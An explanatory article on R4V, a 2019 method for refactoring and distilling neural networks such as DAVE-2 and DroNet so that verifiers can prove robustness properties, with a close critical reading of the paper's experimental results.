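# R4V: Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification

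## The problem in 2019: driving networks too complex to verify

R4V is a method and software tool for making neural networks easier to verify. Verifying a network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only some of those inputs. Verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, fail on many networks in practical use. R4V takes a trained network of this kind, derives a simpler one, trains the simpler network to imitate the original, and passes it to the verifier instead.

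David Shriver, Dong Xu, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew B. Dwyer of the University of Virginia posted *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* on the preprint server arXiv in August 2019. It seems never to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. In August 2025, Shriver's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed the paper only as a preprint, and Dwyer's February 2024 CV did not list R4V among his refereed papers.

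Shriver, the first author, was a doctoral student under Elbaum and Dwyer. His dissertation, *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (Shriver, 2022), addressed the same concern by developing rules for rewriting a problem that a verifier cannot accept into problems that it can. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for part of the R4V work. As an example of the risk, the grant abstract describes a flaw in a network that watches lane markings, which could start a steering correction in the wrong direction and damage the car or injure its passengers.

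### Networks as chains of layers

The simplest neural networks are chains of layers, and each layer holds one number per neuron. The first layer holds the input, such as the colour values of every pixel in a camera image. Each later layer computes its numbers from those in the layer before, and the last layer holds the output, such as a steering angle. A neuron between the first and last layers multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up along with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases.

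The most important activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(z, 0). It leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A whole layer computes max(W·v + b, 0), where v is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. Without the bend at zero, the layers would collapse into one linear formula and the network could represent far less, but the bend also causes most of the difficulty in verification.

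Layers differ in how they connect. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every number from the layer before. In a convolutional layer, the usual choice for images, each neuron receives only a small window of the image, and neurons in the same group share weights, so the layer detects the same edge or texture wherever it occurs. A residual block is a group of layers whose output is added to an unchanged copy of its input. Designers use these blocks because they make very deep networks easier to train, but the layers no longer form a simple chain. The block's input travels along two routes, and a verifier has to track both.

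### What a verifier has to prove

Write N for the network, φ for a condition on inputs and ψ for a condition on outputs. The pair of conditions is the property, and the verifier has to establish that

for all x: φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)).

In words, whenever an input x meets the first condition, the network's output on x meets the second. For example, if N steers a car, φ(x) could hold when x differs from a particular road photograph by at most 2 in any single colour value, a change a person would hardly notice. ψ could then hold when the network's steering angle is within 10 degrees of the known correct angle for that photograph. This is called a local robustness property because it covers only inputs close to one chosen input, so proving it gives no information about how the network steers on a different stretch of road.

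Testing cannot settle even this modest property. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 colour values. If each is a whole number that can change by at most 2 in either direction, it has up to five possible settings, and the number of possible altered images has about 21,000 digits. A verifier therefore analyzes the whole set at once. Many verifiers search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies φ but whose output violates ψ. The property is false if they find one and true if they can show that none exists.

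### Why each neuron can double the work

A ReLU is either on, when it passes its sum through, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which standard methods for linear inequalities can handle quickly. The difficulty is that k neurons allow up to 2^k patterns of on and off.

A network with three ReLUs illustrates the procedure. Its single input x ranges from −1 to 3. The three neurons compute max(x, 0), max(x − 1, 0) and max(x − 2, 0), and the output is the first, minus twice the second, plus twice the third. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron can be on or off, so there are 2^3 = 8 patterns. Four are impossible (for example, the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be above 1 and below 0), which leaves four to check.

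| Neurons that are on | Input x | Output formula | Output values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0 to 1 | x | 0 to 1 |
| First and second | 1 to 2 | 2 − x | 0 to 1 |
| All three | 2 to 3 | x − 2 | 0 to 1 |

The output is at most 1 in every row, so the property is true. If the limit had been 0.9, x = 1 in the second row would have been a counterexample.

With 30 neurons, there are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, patterns. A solver that took a millisecond per pattern would need more than twelve days, and one more neuron would double that to almost twenty-five.

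Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. They also saw the growth in practice when they gave ReLUs to a general-purpose solver as either-or choices. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) attributes the slowness to repeated calls to the simplex method, the standard routine for systems of linear inequalities. The number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

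Verification does not always reach the worst case. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, delays choosing whether each neuron is on or off for as long as it can. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out. The simplex method first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some pairs violate the ReLU rule. Reluplex then repairs those pairs one at a time, which may break a linear constraint and require further repairs. It splits a neuron only when these repairs stop making progress. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes a split as creating two new problems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

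In this way Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2^300 patterns, a 91-digit number. They reported that these networks were ten times the size of the largest that earlier methods had verified. The networks were still tiny compared with one that processes camera images.

### Unsupported layers and inconclusive answers

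*R4V* names two obstacles to using verifiers on such larger networks. The first was that verifiers lagged behind network design. Reluplex, CROWN and ReluVal accepted only fully connected layers. MIPVerify and DeepGo also accepted convolutional layers and max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, but they could not handle residual blocks. A developer's preferred verifier often could not process the network at all. Later tools have narrowed this gap. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, and a recent verifier from Dwyer's group, whose abstract is in NSF's repository of papers, supports a wide range of architectures and activation functions.

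The other obstacle was size. Even if a verifier accepted a large network, it might run out of time or memory, or return "unknown". To avoid going through the patterns one by one, many verifiers compute a range that contains every possible output but may be far too wide. If the whole range is acceptable, the property is true. If part of it is not, the verifier returns "unknown", because the unacceptable values could come from the network itself or only from the loose estimate.

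The three-neuron network above shows how loose an estimate can get. Taken separately, its neurons range from 0 to 3, from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1. Combining the extremes gives an output between −4 and 5, although the true output stays between 0 and 1. The estimate is loose because it ignores that all three neurons depend on the same x. A verifier that relied on it alone would have to return "unknown" for a property that is true. More refined estimates track some of these dependencies, but the error tends to accumulate from layer to layer, so the estimates are loosest for deep networks.

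Both obstacles persisted. In *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, a 2024 dissertation supervised by Dwyer, Xu counted more than 50 verification methods from the preceding six years but still found that the complexity of networks was growing much faster than verifiers' ability to handle it.

### DAVE-2 and DroNet

*R4V: Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* tests its method on two networks that steer vehicles from camera images. One of them, DAVE-2, came from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose researchers presented it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). It had two forerunners: ALVINN, which showed in 1989 that a small fully connected network could steer a car on public roads, and DAVE, which drove off-road and crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. NVIDIA wanted DAVE-2 to be robust enough for public roads and to learn to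 steer directly from images, without engineers having to specify features such as lane markings or write rules about them.

Published descriptions of DAVE-2 vary a little. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022) counts nine layers: one that normalizes the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. R4V counts 13, partly because it includes steps that only rearrange numbers and partly because its copy has a fourth fully connected layer. NVIDIA's trained network was not public, so R4V used a version that other researchers had trained on driving data from the online school Udacity. This version takes colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predicted steering angles and the recorded ones, was 0.008.

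This copy of DAVE-2 has 82,669 neurons, about 275 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. All but about 1,300 are in the convolutional layers, which Reluplex could not accept. In principle, one can rewrite a convolutional layer as a fully connected layer with mostly zero weights, but the first layer of DAVE-2, with 30,000 inputs and about 55,000 neurons, would then have more than 1.6 billion weights.

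DroNet, which Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) designed to fly a drone through city streets, is larger still, with over 475,000 neurons. It takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and produces two outputs, a steering angle and the probability of a collision. It has a convolutional layer with max-pooling, followed by three residual blocks and a fully connected layer. Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues trained it on images from cars for steering and images from a bicycle ridden through a city for collisions. It had a mean squared error of 0.021 on steering and judged collisions correctly 98.3% of the time.

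Wang and colleagues, who wrote the verifier Neurify, had already simplified DAVE-2 by hand to about half its layers and verified that version. R4V was designed to automate the simplification and keep the simplified network's behaviour close to the original's.

### Two borrowed ideas

R4V uses distillation to keep the refactored network's behavior close to the original's. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced distillation under that name in 2015. They wanted to compress a large network, or a collection of networks, into a small one that takes less computation to run. The small network, called the student, learns from the outputs of the large one, called the teacher, and from correct labels where they exist.

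For a network that sorts images into classes, the teacher's outputs carry more information than the labels do. Suppose a teacher gives an image the scores 4 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "tree". The usual conversion turns these into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, while the label is simply "car". The two smaller probabilities indicate that the image is more like a truck than a tree. To give them more weight in training, Hinton and colleagues divided all the scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become about 51%, 31% and 19%, and the student is trained to reproduce those. A steering angle is a single number with no classes to compare, so the student just learns to output the teacher's angle.

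The name R4V, for "refactoring for verification", comes from software engineering. Programmers refactor a program when they reorganize its code without changing what it does, usually to make it easier to read or maintain. Before 2019, researchers had also refactored programs to make them easier to test and to help prove them correct. R4V applies the term to neural networks, but states that its refactoring does not guarantee that the new network, the student, behaves identically to the original, the teacher. Their similarity can be measured on sample images, but they may disagree more on other images.

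A proof about the student is therefore not a proof about the teacher, but it is directly useful to someone willing to deploy the student in the car. Komendantskaya and Aspinall defend this kind of substitution in an outline of their own verification project. They argue that a hand-written program usually has to be verified as it stands, but many different networks can perform the same task with reasonable accuracy, so a developer is free to verify and deploy a different one.

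## How R4V redesigns and retrains a network

A developer who uses R4V begins with two limits: the largest acceptable error, e_max, and the longest acceptable verification time, t_max. e_max sets a minimum for the network's complexity, counted in neurons or weights, because a network with too few neurons cannot fit the data. t_max sets a maximum because verification time grows with complexity. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls the range between them the "complexity sweet spot".

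Networks used in practice tend to lie above this range. Extra neurons usually lower the error, which rises again only when the network becomes very large compared with its training data. A developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has little reason to stop adding neurons. R4V reduces the network's complexity, ideally until verification takes less than t_max while the error is still below e_max. For DAVE-2, Shriver and colleagues set the limits at three hours per property and a mean squared error of 0.01 relative to the original network.

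The sweet spot can also be empty. If the smallest network that meets e_max takes longer than t_max to verify, the developer has to relax one of the limits or find a faster verifier.

### Four operations on layers

R4V changes an architecture with three operations and a helper that applies them to many layers at once. In the formulas below, L is a set of layers, l is a layer before the operation, and l′ is the same layer afterwards. The size of l is #l, ⊥ means "no layer", and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

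| Operation | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| drop(L) | for every l in L: l′ = ⊥ | Removes the layers |
| scale(L, c) | for every l in L: if l ≠ ⊥, then #l′ = ⌊c · #l⌋ | Multiplies the size of each layer by c |
| linearize(L) | for every l in L: if l = block(Add, {I, g}), then l′ = g | Removes the identity path of each residual block |
| forall(N, p, op) | op({l in N : p(l)}) | Applies an operation to every layer of network N that meets condition p |

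A developer may drop any layer that performs a computation except the output layer, which must stay because the student has to produce the same kind of output as the teacher. R4V also does not allow dropping layers that only rearrange numbers, such as Flatten, which turns a grid into a list. Without them, the next layer would receive its input in the wrong shape.

After each change, R4V resizes the layers that follow. Suppose a network passes 1,000 inputs through fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Excluding biases, it has 100,000 + 5,000 + 500 = 105,500 weights. If the developer drops the 50-neuron layer, the last layer receives 100 numbers instead of 50 and needs 1,000 weights instead of 500, so the total falls only to 101,000. Scaling the 100-neuron layer by 0.5 instead would cut the total to 50,000 + 2,500 + 500 = 53,000.

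Dropping a layer can increase the number of weights. A layer of 10 neurons between two layers of 1,000 needs 20,000 weights for its connections on both sides. Without it, the two large layers connect directly and need a million weights.

Scaling changes the number of neurons in a fully connected layer, the number of kernels (sets of shared weights) in a convolutional layer, and the height and width of the image in the input layer. A factor of 0.5 reduces DroNet's input image from 200 by 200 pixels to 100 by 100, which leaves a quarter of the pixels, although the formula taken literally would leave half.

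Linearize arranges the layers of a residual block in a single sequence by removing its identity path. The network keeps its ReLUs, so it is still nonlinear. A residual block receives v and outputs v + g(v), where g is the computation on its main path and the identity path supplies the unchanged v. After linearize, the block outputs only g(v). If one of the numbers in v is 5 and g contributes 0.2, the output drops from 5.2 to 0.2. The old weights are of little use after such a change, so the network needs retraining.

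Shriver and colleagues considered an operation that adds layers, but left it for later because it would make networks more complex. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) lists some further settings that R4V could change by then, including the range of values allowed for each input and the stride of a convolutional layer, which is the distance its window moves at each step.

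### DroNet, step by step

Shriver and colleagues illustrate the operations on DroNet with this expression:

forall(forall(DroNet, isResidual, linearize), isLayer({0, 2, 3}), drop)

Layer 0 is the opening convolutional layer with its max-pooling, and layers 1, 2 and 3 are the three residual blocks. The fully connected output layer has no number here because R4V always keeps it. The inner forall first linearizes every residual block, and the outer forall then drops layers 0, 2 and 3.

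| Step | Numbered layers left | What changes around them |
|---|---|---|
| Original DroNet | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Each residual block has two paths |
| Linearize 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | All layers now form a single chain |
| Drop 0 | 1, 2, 3 | Layer 1 receives the camera image directly |
| Drop 2 | 1, 3 | Layer 3 receives the output of layer 1 |
| Drop 3 | 1 | The output layer receives the output of layer 1 |

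The resulting network passes the image through the main path of what used to be the first residual block, then computes a steering angle and a collision probability. Linearizing blocks 2 and 3 had no effect on the result because R4V later dropped them. In their tests, Shriver and colleagues reached the same architecture by dropping layers 0, 2 and 3 and linearizing only layer 1.

### Training the student

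At this point the student has an architecture but has not been trained. To distil the teacher's behaviour into it, R4V feeds training images to both networks, compares their outputs, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

Shriver and colleagues recommend using the teacher's training data where it is available, because the teacher learned from those examples. The student can also receive a different version of the same data. If the developer has scaled down the input layer, for example, the student receives a smaller copy of the full image given to the teacher.

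What the student learns to reproduce depends on the task. If the network sorts inputs into classes, R4V uses soft targets, which are the teacher's scores for all the classes, and the developer can add hard targets, the correct labels. For a steering angle, the teacher's output itself serves as the hard target. For n images x₁ to xₙ, a teacher T and a student S, the relative error is then

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (S(xᵢ) − T(xᵢ))².

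This formula does not use the steering angles recorded in the car, so the student learns to copy the teacher's mistakes too. The student's error against the recorded angles can be larger than either the teacher's error or the relative error. On the images that gave DAVE-2 its MSE of 0.008, a student with a relative MSE of 0.01 could have an MSE as high as (√0.008 + √0.01)², or about 0.036, if its deviations always added to the teacher's errors. It could also do better than the teacher if its deviations cancelled those errors.

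R4V can stop training when the relative error falls below a threshold, or when training reaches a limit on time or memory. A developer can use these limits to train many candidates briefly and continue only with the promising ones. In their tests, Shriver and colleagues instead trained each DAVE-2 student for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and each DroNet student for 100, then kept the version from the epoch with the lowest relative error on images set aside for validation. In their largest set of DAVE-2 runs, the best version came at epoch 37 on average. They estimated that stopping early would have saved about a fifth of the training time, which averaged 11 hours.

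A single text file controls both the redesign and the training. It specifies the teacher, which must be in ONNX, a format that most machine-learning software can produce. In the example file that Shriver and colleagues print for DroNet, the error threshold is 0.01, the memory limit is 32 gigabytes, and training runs for at most 100 epochs in batches of 32 images. With this file, R4V drops layers 2 and 3, linearizes all residual blocks and scales layer 0 by 0.5, so the student keeps half of the first layer, which the earlier example removed. R4V saves the student in ONNX as well, and separate programs translate it into each verifier's format.

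### Searching for the sweet spot

R4V carries out a redesign that the developer chooses. In the copy of DAVE-2, the developer may drop any of nine layers, five convolutional and four fully connected, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations before any scaling. Training all 512 networks at 11 hours each would take almost eight months on one machine.

Shriver and colleagues recommend a binary search instead. The developer drops enough layers to halve the complexity, trains the student, and tries to verify it. The next candidate keeps more layers if the error is too large, and fewer if verification takes too long or returns "unknown". Each trial halves the remaining range. Once a candidate comes close to meeting both the error and verification requirements, the developer can use scale to make finer adjustments than dropping whole layers allows.

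The search relies on error falling and verification time rising as the network grows, which usually, but not always, happens. It also treats complexity as a single scale, although the 126 ways to drop four of DAVE-2's nine layers may perform differently. Shriver and colleagues left it to future work to also consider each layer's type and position in the search.

They also expected the best balance between accuracy and verifiability to differ from one verifier to another, so they recommended training several students, running several verifiers on each, and choosing the most accurate student that passes. The runs are independent and can be done in parallel. However, a single student must satisfy every property that matters. It isn't enough for one student to provably resist small changes in brightness and another to provably brake for obstacles.

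### What the relative error leaves open

Shriver and colleagues say a student is unlikely to behave exactly like its teacher, partly because training is random. Xu and colleagues point out that training starts from random weights, so even networks with the same architecture and training data come out different. If a developer runs R4V twice with the same file, a proof about one student does not apply to the other.

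Shriver and colleagues use test error instead of equivalence to judge whether a student network preserves its teacher's behaviour. They propose that test error captures a network's behaviour for many applications, so a student that matches the teacher's error has preserved the teacher's behaviour. But two networks can have the same error and still disagree often. Suppose two collision detectors are each right on 98.3% of 10,000 images, the rate reported for DroNet. Each makes 170 mistakes, and if those mistakes fall on different images, the detectors disagree on 340 images.

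The relative error is stricter because it compares the two networks image by image, but it is still an average, so a student can pass despite large errors on a few images. Suppose a student matches the teacher exactly on 9,901 of 10,000 images and is off by 1 on the other 99. Its relative MSE is 99 × 1² / 10,000 = 0.0099, which is below the 0.01 threshold. If the outputs are angles in radians, an error of 1 is about 57 degrees, which could take a car off the road.

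Reporting the largest difference as well as the average would reveal these failures, but only on the sampled images. The sample may contain none of the altered images that a local robustness property covers, and even a relative error of zero would leave the teacher's output on those images unknown.

The verifier may therefore prove that the student stays within 10 degrees of the correct angle on every slightly altered version of a photograph, even though the teacher is off by more than 10 degrees on one of them. A counterexample is easier to use, because the developer can run the teacher on the image where the student fails and see whether the teacher fails too.

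Shriver and colleagues propose deploying the student, so the proof applies to the network that does the steering. But any road tests of the teacher were done on a different network, so the developer may have to repeat them on the student.

### What a proved bound would add

A developer who wants to keep the teacher needs a limit on the difference between the networks that holds for every input the property covers. Suppose someone has proved such a limit, e, so that

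|T(x) − S(x)| ≤ e for every x that meets the property's input condition.

Let a be the correct steering angle, and suppose the verifier proves that the student stays within 10 − e degrees of it on the same inputs. The teacher's distance from a is at most its distance from the student plus the student's distance from a:

|T(x) − a| ≤ |T(x) − S(x)| + |S(x) − a| ≤ e + (10 − e) = 10.

With e = 3, the student has to stay within 7 degrees of the correct angle to guarantee that the teacher stays within 10. If the correct angle is 5 degrees, the verifier has to prove that the student's output lies between −2 and 12, and the teacher's output must then lie between −5 and 15. Proving that the student stays within 10 degrees would only guarantee that the teacher stays within 13.

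Some failures also carry over. If the student is more than 13 degrees off on some input, the teacher is more than 10 degrees off on that input and violates the property. If the student's largest deviation is between 7 and 13 degrees, the teacher could satisfy or violate the property. This undecided range narrows as e gets smaller. If e is more than 10, no student can pass, because it would have to stay within a negative distance of the correct angle.

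The same reasoning applies to DroNet's collision output. If the two networks' probabilities never differ by more than 0.1 on the inputs in question, and the student's probability stays above 0.6, then the teacher's stays above 0.5.

R4V does not compute e, and a small relative error is not a substitute for it. Proving a value for e requires analyzing the teacher, the network that was too complex to verify. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, for instance, Xiang and Shao (2022) compute e from a merged network that contains both the original and its smaller version. The analysis may be worthwhile if there are many properties to check, because a value of e proved for one set of inputs can be reused for every property on that set, and the verifier then only has to analyze the student for each property.

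## The 2019 tests on DroNet and DAVE-2

Shriver and colleagues tested R4V on 10 properties of DAVE-2 and 20 of DroNet. All are local robustness properties around randomly chosen test images, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 2. For DAVE-2, the steering angle must stay within 10 degrees of the angle recorded in the car. Ten of the DroNet properties set the same tolerance for steering, and the other ten require the network to classify the collision risk correctly.

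The DAVE-2 properties follow a design from *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which allowed a deviation of 30 degrees from the network's own output. R4V instead measures from the recorded angle. This gives every student the same test, but it mixes accuracy with robustness, because a student that is 12 degrees off on the unaltered photograph has already failed.

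Besides Reluplex, the tests used three verifiers. ERAN estimates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. Neurify does the same but splits neurons where the range is too loose. Planet uses a solver to search through the neurons' on/off patterns. Each check could take up to 24 hours on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

### Answers from Reluplex and ERAN

Reluplex accepts only fully connected layers, so Shriver and colleagues removed all five convolutional layers from DAVE-2. Reluplex then proved all 10 properties, taking 52 seconds each on average. ERAN used the DeepPoly method to track ranges, and with it could not process DroNet's residual blocks. On the student with a single linearized block, ERAN reported 8 properties true and 12 false, taking just under nine minutes each.

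Two verifiers that could not process the original networks thus gave an answer on every property. But the DAVE-2 student had a relative MSE of 0.062, about six times the limit of 0.01 that Shriver and colleagues set in their later search. Two other students had the same error, although the three differed greatly in size, with 1,325 neurons in the Reluplex student and 161 and 11 in the others.

Shriver and colleagues attribute the 161-neuron student's error to a lack of complexity. That is a poor explanation for the Reluplex student's error, because its first layer connects 30,000 inputs to 1,164 neurons with about 35 million weights, more than 16 times as many as the whole teacher has. ALVINN was also fully connected and was able to steer.

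### Did the students steer at a fixed angle?

A more likely explanation, though only an inference, is that all three students output almost the same angle for every image. The best fixed angle is the average of the teacher's angles, and its error doesn't depend on the size of the network. Training can get stuck at a fixed angle because all three students keep a layer of ten ReLUs just before the output. If all ten output zero for every image, the network outputs only its final bias, and no gradient passes back through the ReLUs to reactivate them. Training can then only move the bias towards the average.

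Published baselines fit this explanation. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) calculated the error of always predicting zero on the Udacity data. Squaring their figures gives an MSE of 0.043 on the test images and 0.074 on the training images. The constant baseline that Loquercio and colleagues report for DroNet's steering data comes to 0.045. The students' 0.062 lies within this range, whereas the NVIDIA architecture that Du and colleagues trained reached about 0.010 on the test images. The comparison is only approximate, because R4V compares students with the teacher's outputs and uses its own selection of images.

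If a network always outputs the same angle, each property is true whenever the recorded angle is within 10 degrees of that angle, and the proof gives no information about how the network responds to a road. Reluplex's speed is consistent with a constant output. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Reluplex took more than 2,500 seconds on each of 15 properties of the 300-ReLU ACAS Xu networks. Those properties cover much wider sets of inputs, and some of the times are totals over several networks, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, 52 seconds for 1,324 ReLUs suggests that Reluplex had to split few of them.

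Running the student network on a few dozen photographs would settle the question. Shriver and colleagues do not report the spread of its outputs or the error of a constant prediction.

### The errors in degrees

The unit of the steering angles also affects whether a fixed angle could pass all ten properties. The tolerance is in degrees, but Shriver and colleagues give no unit for the MSE, and descriptions of the Udacity data conflict. *DeepTest* (2017) and *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treat the angles as fractions of a 25-degree maximum, while Du and colleagues describe them as the inverse of the turning radius. The angles could also be in radians. The square root of the MSE gives a typical gap between the student's and teacher's angles, which converts to degrees as follows.

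| Relative MSE | Typical gap if the unit is radians | Typical gap if 1 means 25 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 14.3° | 6.2° |
| 0.010 (the limit) | 5.7° | 2.5° |
| 0.008 | 5.1° | 2.2° |
| 0.003 | 3.1° | 1.4° |

If the angles are in radians, the Reluplex student typically differs from its teacher by more than the tolerance. It could still pass if most of the ten photographs showed fairly straight road, because a few sharp turns contribute most of a squared error. If 1 means 25 degrees, passing is even easier. The test-set baseline of 0.043 then equals about 27 square degrees, so at most 27% of the recorded angles can be more than 10 degrees from zero. A network that always steered straight ahead would satisfy at least 73% of such properties.

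The teacher's error is uncertain too. The network comes from *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which reports an accuracy of 99.91% for its full copy of DAVE-2, with accuracy defined as one minus the MSE. That implies an MSE of 0.0009, while R4V reports 0.008. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) gives the error as 0.09 for a DAVE-2 network from the same source. This agrees with R4V's figure if 0.09 is actually the square root of the MSE, since √0.008 is about 0.089.

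### ERAN's twelve false results

The DroNet student does not seem to output a constant. Shriver and colleagues report a steering MSE of 0.020 and a collision accuracy of 97.9% for it, compared with 0.045 and 75.6% for the constant baseline of Loquercio and colleagues.

The paper does not make clear whether the DroNet student's figures compare it with the original network or with the recorded data. The results describe the figures as relative to the original network, but the description of the method refers to the "target steering angle", which could mean the recorded one. The original network scored 0.021 and 98.3% against the recorded data, and the student's figures are so close to these that they probably use the recorded data too. If so, they show that the student performs about as well as the original network, but not how often the two disagree. For DAVE-2, the reference must be the original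 network, because the results list its error as zero.

ERAN's 12 "false" results raise a separate problem. Shriver and colleagues modified ERAN to return DeepPoly's estimated range of steering angles, then checked whether it fell within the property's limits. If the range extends past those limits, the answer should normally be "unknown". The researchers describe no search for counterexamples, yet report no unknowns.

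The range alone proves a property false only if the whole range lies outside the limits, which would mean the student is already wrong on the unaltered image. Only ten properties concern steering, so at least two of the 12 false results concern collisions. A student that is right 97.9% of the time would get two or more of ten random images wrong only about 2% of the time. So some of the 12 are probably properties that ERAN failed to prove, and the student may satisfy them.

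### Faster answers from Neurify

Neurify could process the original DAVE-2, but it sometimes crashed, so Shriver and colleagues took the best of up to five attempts. It averaged 20,318 seconds (5.6 hours) per property and returned "unknown" for all ten properties. On a student with two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, it proved all ten, averaging 2,449 seconds (about 41 minutes) each. Including 11 hours to train the student, the ten proofs would take about 18 hours, compared with 56 hours for ten unknowns on the original.

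The student has the same sequence of layers as the network that Wang and colleagues had simplified by hand, but the two differ. The hand-simplified network moves its convolutional windows five pixels at a time and has 10,276 ReLUs. R4V's student has about 72,800 ReLUs, based on DAVE-2's layer sizes.

The smaller network nevertheless did much worse. With the same pixel change of 2 and the looser tolerance of 30 degrees, Wang and colleagues proved one of ten properties and found counterexamples to two. The other seven exceeded the one-hour limit. R4V's student may have learned to react less to small pixel changes. It may also react too little to the road, and Shriver and colleagues don't report an error for it that could rule this out. Another student with the same two convolutional layers and all the fully connected layers reached a relative MSE of 0.008, so the convolutional layers can support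 more than a fixed steering angle.

### Planet and the 10-by-10 images

Planet failed to settle any of the 20 properties of the original DroNet within a day. Shriver and colleagues removed the same layers as for ERAN, and also had to shrink the input from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10. Planet then proved one property in 1,155 seconds, found two false, and ran out of time or memory on the other 17.

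The paper's text and table differ on these results. According to the text, Planet settled three of 10 properties and took a little over 16.5 hours to show one false. The table lists 20 properties and an average time of 45,423 seconds, or 12.6 hours. The table's count matches the design of the tests, so it is probably correct.

Even on the better reading, the result is weak for a 400-fold cut in the number of pixels. ERAN had processed a similar student on full-size images in under nine minutes per property. The choice of verifier made more difference here than the smaller images did, although ERAN only estimates a range, while Planet searches for an exact answer.

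Whether the one proof on small images also applies to full-size ones depends on the resizing method. Suppose that each small pixel is the average of a block of 20 by 20 pixels. If no full-size pixel changes by more than 2, no average does either, so the proof covers every full-size image in the original property, provided that the drone always shrinks the image before passing it to the student. Some resizing methods also sharpen the image by giving certain pixels negative weights. Changes of at most 2 in the full-size pixels could then change a small pixel by more than 2, which the proof would not cover.

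With averaging, the proof also covers full-size images that the original property leaves out. Three pixels in every block could switch from black to white, because that changes the block's average by only about 3 × 255 / 400 = 1.9. This extra coverage can be undesirable. An object that fills 50 pixels of a block and is 16 grey levels darker than its background lowers the average by 50 × 16 / 400 = 2. If Planet proves that the student reports no collision around an image without the object, the student must also report no collision when the object is there.

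Shriver and colleagues do not report how well the small-image student steers or detects collisions.

### Sixteen students of DAVE-2

The most convincing results come from the search for a DAVE-2 student with a relative MSE under 0.01 and a verification time of at most three hours per property. After the original network, Shriver and colleagues tried the 11-neuron student, which Neurify verified in seconds but whose error was 0.062. They then tried removing four layers, and later two, testing convolutional and fully connected layers separately each time. Removing all four fully connected layers gave an error of 0.008, but Neurify could not process the resulting network.

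The researchers chose the student without the fully connected layers of 1,164 and 100 neurons. It had a relative MSE of 0.003, and Neurify proved all ten properties, taking just under three hours for the slowest. They then trained another 11 students to map the trade-off more fully. Three of the 16 students in total met both limits.

These three students match the teacher much more closely than a fixed angle would. If 0.062 is the error of a fixed angle, the chosen student's error is about 95% lower and the other two students' errors are about 87% lower. However, the proofs cover only ten photographs. A student that failed on a quarter of all photographs would still pass on all ten about 6% of the time if they were chosen at random.

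### Neurons, weights and depth

Shriver and colleagues sort their students by number of neurons, but this is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The layer sizes that Xu and colleagues list for DAVE-2 make it possible to work out the weights as well. The last convolutional layer has 1,600 neurons, and fully connected layers of 1,164, 100, 50 and 10 follow. Removing the layers of 1,164 and 100 replaces three sets of connections with one:

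1,600 × 1,164 + 1,164 × 100 + 100 × 50 = 1,983,800 weights before

1,600 × 50 = 80,000 weights after

The chosen student thus loses 1,264 of 82,669 neurons, or 1.5%, but about 90% of the teacher's 2,116,983 weights and biases. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of the other students in the table below. The speed-ups are those reported for Neurify.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Weights and biases | Relative MSE | Speed-up | Properties verified |
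|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 2.1 million | 0 | – | 0 of 10 |
| Fully connected layers of 1,164 and 100 | 81,405 | 0.2 million | 0.003 | 3.6 times | 10 of 10 |
| Last two convolutional | 77,933 | 4.7 million | 0.005 | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Last three convolutional | 74,045 | 20 million | 0.008 | 6.3 times | 10 of 10 |
| Last four convolutional | 56,621 | 64 million | 0.008 | 9.4 times | 10 of 10 |

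The student with 77,933 neurons has fewer neurons than the chosen student, but Neurify did worse on it, returning three unknowns and running out of time once. This might be because it has more than twice as many weights as the teacher, although the student with 64 million weights, about 30 times as many as the teacher, was the fastest of all to verify.

Depth fits the results better. The teacher has ten layers with weights, and the three students that met both limits have eight, seven and six. Those with fewer layers had larger speed-ups, which is consistent with loose estimates accumulating from layer to layer. Depth does not explain why the student that lost two convolutional layers did worse than the chosen one, though both have eight layers.

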